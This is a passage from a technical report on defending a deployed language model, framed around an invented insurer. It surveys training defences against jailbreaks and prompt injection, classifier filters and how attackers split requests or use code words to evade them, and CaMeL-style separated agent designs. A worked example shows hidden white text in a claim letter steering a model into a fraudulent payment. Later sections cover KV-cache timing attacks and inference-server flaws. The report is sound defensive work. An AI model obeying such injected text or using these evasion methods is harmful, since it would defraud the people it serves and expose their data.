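Latent adversarial training avoids the search over text. For a harmful request, the training program looks for a small disturbance, δ, that makes the model comply when added to its activations, then trains the weights to refuse anyway. The inner part of the formula becomes:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *h*(*x*) + δ, *y*)

where *h*(*x*) stands for the activations and ε limits the size of the disturbance. Activations can change by tiny amounts, so the gradient is as useful here as it is for pixels. According to *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), this makes large-scale adversarial training practical.

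*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) warns that a disturbance that is too strong can make the model's answers worse in general, while one that is too weak teaches it little. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes tests with six kinds of jailbreak, from plain harmful requests to automated searches for effective wording, and reports greater resistance with minimal side effects.

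Training a model to resist disturbances inside it may not protect it from real attacks, because those disturbances may not correspond to any text a person could write. Chen and colleagues tried a related shortcut against prompt injection, disturbing the numbers that represent the input tokens, and found it ineffective. The evidence that this kind of training works is therefore stronger for jailbreaks than for prompt injections.

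Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, are a training method that doesn't require a search for attacks. Training on harmful conversations pushes the model's activations away from the original model's until the two are unrelated. A second term in the loss keeps the activations for harmless text close to where they were. If a jailbreak later gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the output should break down into nonsense. The idea is that a model has to represent harmful content internally before it can write it, however the attacker words the request. The protection may not cover kinds of harm missing from the training examples.

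The insurer has the weights, so it could use either method. Training an adapter on selected layers would keep the computation modest. The insurer would then have to check that the model still answers ordinary questions about injuries and fires. Neither method would do much against an instruction that is harmless in itself, such as one to add £400 to a payment.

### Teaching the model whose instructions count

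The instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in a prompt, and models are trained to respect the ranking. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in 2024 with three levels: the system message, the user, and tool outputs. OpenAI later added a developer level between the system message and the user.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule as a process of elimination. It starts with all possible answers and goes through the sources from highest rank to lowest. Each source's instructions narrow the set of acceptable answers, unless they would leave none, in which case the model ignores them. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no answer satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request.

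The training tasks have high-ranking rules simple enough that a short program can check whether the answer follows them. An attacker model writes lower-ranking messages designed to make the model break these rules, tries them on the current version of the model and revises them. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, so a model that refuses everything doesn't earn a high score.

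This training raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini from 84.1% to 94.1% on 16 tests covering jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and injections through tools. Against human attackers who adapted to the model, the score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model became slightly less pleasant to use. It beat an older OpenAI model in 66% of ordinary chats, down from 71%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The dataset is public, so the insurer could train on it, but it would need to run reinforcement learning with an attacker model alongside.

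*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evaluations in which commercial models gave the user's request too much weight relative to the system message. The hierarchy itself also permits too much for the insurer's purposes. An instruction in a letter still counts if it doesn't conflict with anything above it, and a request to copy a summary to another address may not conflict with anything the developer wrote.

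### Separating the data

StruQ takes a stricter approach by giving untrusted text its own message type and training the model never to obey instructions in it. *SecAlign* (2024) added preference training on pairs of answers.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a pair. The trusted instruction asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the data field contains the word "omelette" followed by a planted question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected one is an account of yoga. A program can make such pairs by planting one example's instruction in another example's data and having the unmodified model answer each task separately. The insurer could do the same with its own letters, for instance by planting "List the policy's exclusions" in a letter the model is supposed to summarise.

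The original SecAlign cut the share of tool-use tasks that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed from 59.8% to 6.2%. Its training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which was often the user's own. The answers in those examples also came from an outdated model. Meta-SecAlign varies the position and uses the model's own answers. Either change alone raised the completion rate only to 15.5%, but together they raised it to 84.5%, higher than before any defence. The other models tested showed no such gain.

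Meta-SecAlign does well against fixed attacks but fails against attackers who keep adjusting their text to the model's responses. SecPO therefore trains on the stronger injections described above, and also changes the loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( *p*(*g* | *x*′) / *p*₀(*g* | *x*) ) − log( *p*(*b* | *x*′) / *p*₀(*b* | *x*) ) ] )

The prompt is *x* without the injection and *x*′ with it, *g* is the good answer, and *b* is the bad one. The model being trained assigns the probabilities *p*, and the original model assigns *p*₀. β is a fixed setting, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Ordinary DPO uses *x*′ in all four places, so it keeps the model being trained close to the original model's response to the attack, which is usually to follow the injected instruction. SecPO instead compares the model being trained with the original model's behavior on *x*. As a result, the examples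 in which the injection most strongly misleads the original model have more influence on training.

Both versions in this table started from Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model about the size of the insurer's. The figures are attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections, text tasks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Evolving search, up to 800 attempts, text tasks | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
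| Branching search, up to 800 attempts, text tasks | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| Specially trained attacker model, 10 attempts, text tasks | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Evolving search, up to 800 attempts, tool tasks | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Fixed injections, 1,838 realistic agent tasks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

SecPO seems to reduce the model's usefulness very little. The model averaged 89.1% on six general benchmarks, compared with 88.9% before SecPO, and it completed as many tasks as the undefended model in a test that required it to change its plans in response to what it read.

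The 8.8% comes from only 80 cases, seven of which succeeded. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90, which wouldn't deter an attacker seeking a fraudulent payment of thousands of pounds. The remaining attacks often disguised an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on realistic agent tasks, the model also completed the user's task, so the user might notice nothing wrong.

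Results also depend heavily on the choice of attack, so a good result against one attack is little reason to trust a defence. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a related project, scores every token of an answer separately, because a model often does both the user's task and the attacker's in the same answer. This reduced the trained attacker's success rate from 94.0% to 9.0%. But the evolving search succeeded 86.7% of the time when the SecPO team ran it against the same defence. Retraining with SecPO's stronger examples brought that down to 34.4%.

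The insurer could apply SecPO itself. SecPO's developers released the training examples, which already include the injections, and training the 27-billion-parameter model on them took seven hours on eight GPUs. The application still has to label every letter as untrusted, and the training doesn't cover jailbreaks. The researchers switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, so the figures don't apply to a model that uses it.

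Claim letters are full of legitimate requests, such as "please write to my new address". SecPO trains the model to answer as if a planted instruction weren't there. A model that learned this too broadly might leave legitimate requests out of its summary, so the insurer should test for such omissions. Some injections will still succeed, which is another reason to limit what the payment tool can do.

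### Filters around the model

A company can also have separate programs check what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma et al., 2025) are built from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A language model generates example prompts and answers for the items on the list, then translates them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers train one classifier to recognise forbidden prompts and another to recognise forbidden answers. If the rules change, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

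In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, these classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computation by about 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around that system. Attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or had the model answer in code words that a filter couldn't understand without seeing the prompt. Such tricks also make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

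The successor reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing, and works in two stages to save computation. The first stage is a linear probe, which calculates the probability of harm from a weighted sum of the model's own activations, *h*:

*p* = σ(*W* · *h* + *b*)

Training on labelled conversations sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes *h*. Averaging its scores over neighbouring tokens prevents one odd word from raising an alarm. In about 5.5% of exchanges, the score was high enough that the system passed the text to a second, separately trained language model and combined both scores.

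In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system would have refused 0.05% of requests, down from 0.38% for the older one. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture may explain little of the improvement. The saving in computation is clearer, because the new filters need only 3.5% as much as the rebuilt ones. If the rebuilt filters added 23% to the computation needed to run the model, the new ones would add about 0.8% (3.5% of 23%).

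Human testers made about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. One discovery is too few to estimate the rate precisely. Nobody found a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions, although outside experts using automated tools had done so against an intermediate version with considerable effort. All the target questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the results give little evidence of how well the filters would work in another field.

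The insurer could build a small version with its own list of rules, which might forbid writing false claims or revealing one customer's details to another. Because the insurer has access to the model's activations, it can use a probe. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The main work would be writing the rules and checking the generated examples.

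At 250,000 answers a day, refusal rates of 0.05% and 0.38% would mean 125 and 950 refusals. These might mostly affect the insurer's fraud team, whose members discuss false claims all day. In Anthropic's tests, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did. The insurer should therefore set the threshold using its own traffic and give staff a quick way to appeal wrongful refusals. A content filter would also miss a slightly inflated payment because, like a command monitor that can't see the claim file, it can't check the amount against the claim.

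### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

A company can damage a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmless data, as Qi and colleagues reported in 2023. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), He and colleagues later found that harmless examples do more damage if they resemble harmful ones in the model's activations or gradients. The insurer's worked examples about arson and staged accidents might resemble harmful ones in this way.

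*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning two more recent open-weight models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, on a set of maths problems also substantially weakened their refusals, though less than training on harmful material did.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that such training disrupts the model's refusal mechanism, and that this also explains why safety can be recovered. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) supports this account, at least for models that process sound, which still detected harmful requests after fine-tuning but refused them less often. If the same is true of text models, a company may be able to restore refusals fairly cheaply, because the model doesn't have to relearn what is harmful.

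The simplest remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data. However, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that this also teaches the model to associate refusal with the harmless words in those examples. If the insurer adds refusals to write fake injury reports, it should also add ordinary requests to summarise real ones. The right proportion will depend on the model and the data, so the insurer has to find it by testing.

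RefusalGuard instead constrains fine-tuning to protect the internal structure that refusals depend on. It preserved refusals much better than ordinary fine-tuning did, but it can lower task performance. In a harder test with harmful training data, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.5% on maths with RefusalGuard, 70.0% with circuit breakers and 72.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. An insurer that controls its own training data would probably do better to start with the mixed examples.

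Whatever remedy it chooses, the company should put the same harmful requests to the model before and after every training run and compare how often it gives an unsafe answer. It should also test harmless requests that sound risky, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first test. Later training may weaken resistance to prompt injection in the same way as it weakens refusals. The insurer should therefore train the model against injection after the training on letters and worked examples, and repeat the injection tests whenever it changes the weights again.

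## How can the surrounding application limit the harm of a hijacked model?

Some injections get past even the best training, so the software around the model has to limit what a fooled model can do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that some injections may always get through.

In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name or a search term, and the database runs them. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's text apart, but they can't do the same for a language model's prompt.

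David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker doesn't have. Engineers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program but not in a language model, so a company should assume that anyone who gets text into the prompt can use every tool the model has. If the company can't tolerate the risk that remains after its other precautions, a language model may be wrong for the job.

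### Could better training be enough?

Some recent results support the opposing view, that training will make models resistant enough for many uses. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 injection tests against GPT-5.5 with no protection around the model, and none succeeded. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for injections against agents, tested a coding agent that types commands into a terminal. Two controls outside the model made no clear difference in nine of ten comparisons, while a model trained with Meta-SecAlign resisted better. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion about the two controls to its own adaptations of them. Still, a terminal command can do almost anything, so rules that permit useful commands may well permit harmful ones too.

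GPT-5.5's perfect score came from a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading it as general immunity. In a large public competition, attackers who could adapt succeeded against every leading model. Attackers also succeed more often when they can make repeated attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the older Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

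Training may well be enough when an injection can only spoil a summary that an employee checks, as in the invented insurer's staff version, but it isn't enough for a model that proposes payments.

### Controls around the model

Many applications give the model a single service account that can read and change whatever any user might need. Running each tool with the rights of the user who made the request is safer, because a customer's session can then open only that customer's claims, whatever tool calls the model makes. David C recommends reducing the model's rights to those of the person whose text it is processing, a stricter rule that came out of an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, an employee may be allowed to change a claim file, but a model processing a claimant's letter for that employee should be able to do only what the claimant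 could.

A gateway is an ordinary program that checks every tool call before it runs. The one in *LivePI* (2026) allows a call, blocks it or sends it to a person. It applies fixed rules based on the tool, the arguments, the estimated cost and whether the session has already taken in untrusted text. Microsoft advises developers to treat arguments chosen by a model like input from a web form and to check them against lists of permitted values. The insurer's gateway could block any payment to an account that isn't on the customer's record, whether an injection or a backdoor caused the call.

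Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a gateway for which a language model writes the rules, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the data an agent reads during office, banking and messaging tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then disguised the harmful action as an already authorised step to try to fool the rule-writing model, but this attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

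But the protection also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for a security firm that builds such tools, and they concede that their attack may have been weak. A company with only a few tools can write the rules by hand, which avoids the extra calls and the risk of an attacker manipulating the model that writes the rules.

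When an application looks up documents for the model, the search itself should apply the user's access rights, so that text the user isn't allowed to see never enters the prompt. Filtering the answer afterwards is less reliable because the model may have paraphrased the secret. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* explains that connecting an app to ChatGPT doesn't override the permissions in the source system. A company that copies documents into its own search index has to copy the permissions too, and update them when an employee changes teams.

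The insurer should guard its index as carefully as the letters. The index usually stores embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that reconstructs personal data from intercepted embeddings.

The application should treat the model's output as untrusted too. If the application inserts an answer into a web page unchecked, an injected script could run in the reader's browser. A hijacked model can also write an image link with a customer's details in the address, and the browser sends those details to the attacker's server when it loads the image. The application should display answers as plain text, remove links and images that don't point to approved sites, and never run an answer as code or as a database query.

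Finally, a person should approve actions that nobody can undo. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. If the insurer's customer version proposed 400 payments a day and each took five minutes to check carefully, checking them all would take about 33 hours. The gateway should therefore pass payments that match independent records and send people only the rest. The approval screen should show the amount and account directly from the proposed call, next to those records, because a hijacked model could write a convincing explanation for a fraudulent payment.

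### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe how CaMeL works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague.

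1. The planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the result to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them in a variable. The planning model can refer to the variable but never sees its contents.
3. The interpreter gives the notes to a reading model that has no tools. An instruction hidden in the notes may fool this model, but can change only the text it returns.
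4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. The summary inherits the labels of the notes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the labels on the call's arguments. It could refuse to send private text to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

The labels matter because an injection can still change the data that a fixed program uses. If the user had asked the assistant to send the summary to whoever chaired the meeting, the program would take the address from the notes, and an injection could replace it with the attacker's. The label shows where the address came from, so a policy can block the email or require the user's approval.

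Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL is meant to stop a specific kind of injection, and no injection of that kind succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They switched off the label policies and relied on the separation alone. Averaged over five models, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Usefulness fell more than in the original test. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

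Most of the failures occurred because the planning model has to write its program before the data is read. If a letter mentions a second invoice, an ordinary agent can fetch it, but CaMeL can take only the steps already in its program. The planning model also needs each tool's output format in advance, so engineers must document it for every tool.

All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. An agent put text from a website into its message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. No attack succeeded once instructions and data were sent separately and any instructions that depended on a tool's output were rejected. The additional loss on the maintenance tasks averaged 3.2 points. A company whose agents pass work to each other needs some protection of this kind, even if each agent is secure on its own.

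The strictness of the policies also matters a great deal. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL in *The LLMbda Calculus*. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became far less useful. Some injections succeeded when the policies were off. In two runs, the planning model was asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and it wrote a loop that carried out whatever the file contained.

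### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL protects actions but does not ensure that text is accurate. An injection can still make the reading model write a summary that leaves out the reason to reject a claim. Showing employees the original passages beside the summary helps a little.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, including anything the user has pasted into it from elsewhere. The CaMeL paper demonstrates an attack that leaks information about private data indirectly, through an error the attacker triggers. Garby and colleagues found that a value can keep its trusted label even when it depends on an untrusted condition.

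The hardest case is a task in which untrusted text has to determine the action, such as adding a meeting to a calendar because an email proposes one. CaMeL can ask the user to confirm the action, but users who are tired of approving requests may not check it carefully. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest unsolved problem in the field.

### Simpler designs and a rule of thumb

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom also developed CaMeL, describe six designs for narrower agents. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

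| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | Get a wrong value for the attacker's own document |
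| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted values by name, and a model without tools reads them | Change those values |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion |

Most of these are easier to build than CaMeL because they don't need its labels. They suit companies whose agents do a few known tasks. CaMeL makes more sense for an assistant that has to handle requests nobody planned for, provided its model is good at writing programs.

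Developers can use a simpler rule to check whether an agent needs such a design. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, because an attacker can then steal the data. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" extends this to other kinds of harm. As Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* summarises it, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself.

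An agent that needs all three can still comply if the company puts controls on one of them. In an example from Meta, an agent asks a person to confirm every reservation or deposit and opens only web addresses from trusted sources.

The rule takes minutes to apply, while CaMeL takes many companies months of engineering, but the rule is much less precise. It doesn't specify how strong the control has to be, and an agent that complies can still mislead its user. The insurer's customer version does all three things, since it reads letters, opens claim files and proposes payments, so it needs a separated design, human approval, or both.

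OpenAI applied similar reasoning to ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode, which it announced in February 2026 and began releasing to individual users in June, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*. The setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web, and disables the features for long research and for acting on websites. These limits are fixed, so an injection can't make the model lift them. According to the help page, injected text can still make an answer wrong, and data may still leak through connected apps. Willison welcomed the setting but concluded that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against determined data thieves.

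### A letter with hidden instructions

Suppose a claimant sends the invented insurer a repair invoice for £1,850. White text on the white page tells the model to record the total as £2,250, note that an engineer has approved it, and pay the money into a different account.

In a design with broad access, one model can read and edit any claim file, propose payments and send emails, all through one service account. The model reads the letter and follows the hidden text. It changes the total and the account in the claim file, proposes a payment of £2,250 and mentions the engineer's approval in its summary. The employee who approves payments compares the proposal with the claim file and finds that they match, because the model wrote both. With different hidden text, the model could have looked up other customers' claims and emailed them to the attacker.

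The separated design assumes that the customer may be the attacker. Unlike CaMeL, it therefore doesn't let her request shape the program. Claims involve only a few tasks, so the insurer's engineers can write a program for each one in advance, and the customer's message only selects which one runs. This also means the insurer's 30-billion-parameter model doesn't have to write programs, which it would probably do worse than the strongest models.

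The program for repair invoices works as follows:

1. It opens the claim with the customer's own rights, so it can't reach anyone else's file.
2. It gives the letter to a reading model that has no tools and may return only a garage's name, a date and a total. The hidden text makes this model return £2,250. The false note about the engineer has no field to go in, so the program discards it.
3. It takes the bank account from the customer's record and the engineer's estimate from the claim file. The reading model can't change either.
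4. It labels the total as coming from the claimant and sends the proposed payment to the gateway.
5. The gateway requires an independent figure for any amount with that label. The engineer's estimate is £1,850, so it holds the payment and shows an employee both figures beside an image of the page.

The employee sees £1,850 printed on the invoice and rejects the higher amount. The injection fails to change the account, access other claims or fake an approval.

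The attack would have been more likely to succeed if the claim had no engineer's estimate. The program would then have had nothing to compare with the total, and the labels would have shown only that the figure came from the claimant, which is where it should come from. Garby and colleagues report that four independently designed defences, including CaMeL, left the same few cases unsolved, among them a payment that a document dictates. They think such cases mark the limit of what tracking the source of data can achieve.

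Here, though, the hidden text gains the claimant little more than printing £2,250 on the invoice would. That would be ordinary insurance fraud, which the insurer already has staff and procedures to catch. The insurer could pay small claims without checking a second source, accept some losses, and require a call to the garage for claims above a set limit.

The insurer should also log every payment the gateway holds and every answer from the reading model that doesn't fit the permitted fields. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack early. Several odd totals from the same garage within a week would be worth investigating, even if the gateway had stopped them all.

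## How are the inference server and its hardware attacked and protected?

An attacker who takes over the inference server gets the weights and every prompt without having to fool the model. Several of the best-documented attacks exploit the features that make the server fast, and many of the fixes slow it down.

### How one server answers many people

The server first runs the whole prompt through the model, a stage called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, the key and the value, which the layer uses again for all later tokens. The server stores them in the KV cache in GPU memory instead of recomputing them at each step.

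This cache is large. If the invented insurer's model had 60 layers that each stored 2,048 numbers per token, at two bytes each, a 4,000-token letter would take up about 1 GB of cache. By default, vLLM, a popular open-source inference server, uses 90% of a GPU's memory for the weights, the cache and intermediate results, according to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*. At that setting, the insurer's 60 GB of weights would leave at most 84 GB on two 80 GB GPUs for all users' cached text.

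To use the GPUs efficiently, the server processes many users' requests together in batches. Users therefore compete for memory and computing time, and a few heavy requests can slow everyone down. The server may also split the model over several GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results. If those GPUs are in different machines, the results travel over a network that an intruder might reach. The server usually streams the answer, sending each token as soon as it is generated. Encryption hides the text, but someone watching the network can still see the size and timing of the packets.

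### Flaws in the server software

vLLM can use an add-on called Mooncake to move KV caches between machines. In versions from 0.6.5 until the fix in 0.8.5, vLLM unpacked Mooncake's messages with pickle, the format that can run a program as it loads, and listened for them on every network interface. An attacker who reached the port could run code on the server, according to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025). The Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Servers without Mooncake were not vulnerable.

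*PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a similar flaw in PyNcclPipe, another vLLM component for moving caches. An attacker who sends it malicious data could take control of the server, although the developers intended the component to be reachable only over a private network. The flaw affects only vLLM's older engine, V0, so a company can avoid it by using V1.

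Maintainers sometimes decide not to fix a vulnerability. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* describes one in the messages that the V0 engine sends between machines running one model together. The maintainers judged a fix too invasive for an engine that had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They advised anyone still running V0 across several machines to keep them on a secure network.

That advice applies to fully updated servers too, because the designers of these internal channels deliberately left out security. According to vLLM's security guide, PyTorch's software for communication between GPU workers omits access checks for speed and sends messages unencrypted. The software also opens a port on every network interface by default, even when the model runs on one machine. An intruder who reached these channels might read customers' text or feed false data into the model's calculations. The company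 should therefore give the workers their own network and have a firewall block every incoming connection except those to the port that receives prompts.

The prompt port needs protection as well. vLLM lets the operator set an API key, but the key covers only some of the server's endpoints, which are addresses for different kinds of request. Someone who can connect but doesn't have the key can still get answers through */invocations*, pause the service, or change the model through */update_weights*. The guide recommends a reverse proxy, a program that sits in front of the server and passes on only requests to approved endpoints. The insurer's application probably needs only the chat endpoint.

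### Guessing another user's prompt from the response time

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt. Servers save work by keeping the KV cache of earlier requests and reusing it when a new request starts with the same text. The new answer then begins sooner, which reveals that somebody has already sent that text.

If a customer of the invented insurer has just asked the chatbot, "Does my policy cover treatment for", followed by the name of an illness, another customer could work out the illness by sending the same question with one illness after another and seeing which answer starts fastest. This wouldn't reveal who had asked unless the question contained a name, which the attacker could guess in the same way. vLLM's guide cites research in which response times distinguished cached from uncached text almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.99) when only eight tokens matched.

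*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares the published attacks. One of them, PromptPeek, succeeded 95% to 99% of the time and needed 148 to 306 requests per token, so recovering a ten-token phrase would take about 1,500 to 3,000 requests. A limit of 500 requests a day would spread the attack over three to six days, and the server might delete the cached text before it finished. An attacker with several accounts could work faster. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) examines how heavy load can make the timing unreliable, though an attacker can wait until the load drops.

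Adding random delays is a poor defence. Chu and colleagues argue that the server would have to make cached answers nearly as slow as uncached ones, which would cancel most of the benefit of caching. *Mirage* (2026) also assumes an attacker who times the whole streamed answer, so delaying only the first token might not be enough.

A better defence is to give each user a separate cache. In vLLM, the application can add a secret called a cache salt to each request. The server identifies cached text by its hash and mixes the salt into the hash of the first block, so only requests with the same salt can share a cache. The salt must be long and random, because an attacker who guessed another user's salt could probe that user's cache. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) uses a secret key to tie the salt to the user's verified identity, which stops users from choosing their own salt.

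In Chu and colleagues' measurements, separate caches increased the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3% to 38.9% for one with 70 billion. The insurer's model is between these two in size, but the delay also depends on how much text its users have in common. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes boundary salting, a variant that it says can isolate users without losing the reuse between them.

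Chu and colleagues' own system, SafeKV, keeps new text private until detection software has classified it as harmless, then allows all users' requests to reuse it. This reduced the extra delay by up to 40.58% compared with full separation. But any private details the software misses may become visible to others, at least until a monitor detects suspicious reuse. Claim letters contain many such details, so the insurer should accept the longer delay of full separation.

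Photographs can leak more directly. vLLM lets an application give each photograph an ID so that the server doesn't have to hash the file. If two customers' photographs have the same ID, the second customer gets an answer based on the first one's photograph. An application that built IDs from claim numbers would let an attacker ask questions about somebody else's photographs. Using random IDs or leaving the ID out prevents this.

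### Topics that show through encryption

Standard web encryption adds a constant number of bytes to each message, so if a server streams one token per message, an eavesdropper can work out the length of every token.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet sizes and times reveal what people are asking about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and times alone. An internet provider or someone on the same café Wi-Fi could carry out this attack.

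For over half the models, the researchers estimate that the attack could find 5% to 20% of the conversations about money laundering without a false alarm, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. But the test was too small to show how the attack performs when the topic is that rare. For several models, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 100% to 10.5% when the attack tries to find half of the target conversations, and one false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations would be enough to cause that drop (arithmetic). The topic clearly leaks, but how useful the leak is for mass surveillance remains uncertain.

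The researchers tested three defences and measured how well the classifier still separated the topics, on a scale where 100% is perfect. On versions of GPT-4o mini, padding each token with random text lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, although most other models tested benefited much more. Injecting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted random padding, and McDonald and Bar Or think attacks using current techniques probably no longer pose a practical risk.

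The insurer could send tokens in groups of five and pad each group. If the model wrote 50 tokens a second, the first words would appear only 0.08 seconds later. The padding should be added after the traffic leaves the link whose outbound cap protects the weights, or it would count toward that cap. Sending the whole answer at once would leak even less, but staff would see nothing until the model finished writing.

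### Overloading the server with long answers

Denial-of-service attacks ordinarily need a flood of requests, but a handful can overload a language model, because a short prompt such as "count to 100,000 in words" may keep it generating for a long time. The attacker may not even need an account. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also considers attackers who plant text in documents to increase the computation needed to process them. A claim letter, for example, could contain such an instruction.

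There is little research on this problem. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, only 13.3% in total dealt mainly with availability and cost, accountability, or whether providers deliver the model they promise.

Limiting the number of requests doesn't help much, because requests vary widely in size. At about 4.5 characters per token, one of the insurer's 2 kB answers is roughly 440 tokens long, and an employee receives about 22,000 tokens a day. An account limited to 500 requests a day could still generate 5 million tokens at 10,000 per request, as much as about 225 employees normally receive. Limiting each account to 220,000 tokens a day instead would still allow ten times normal use.

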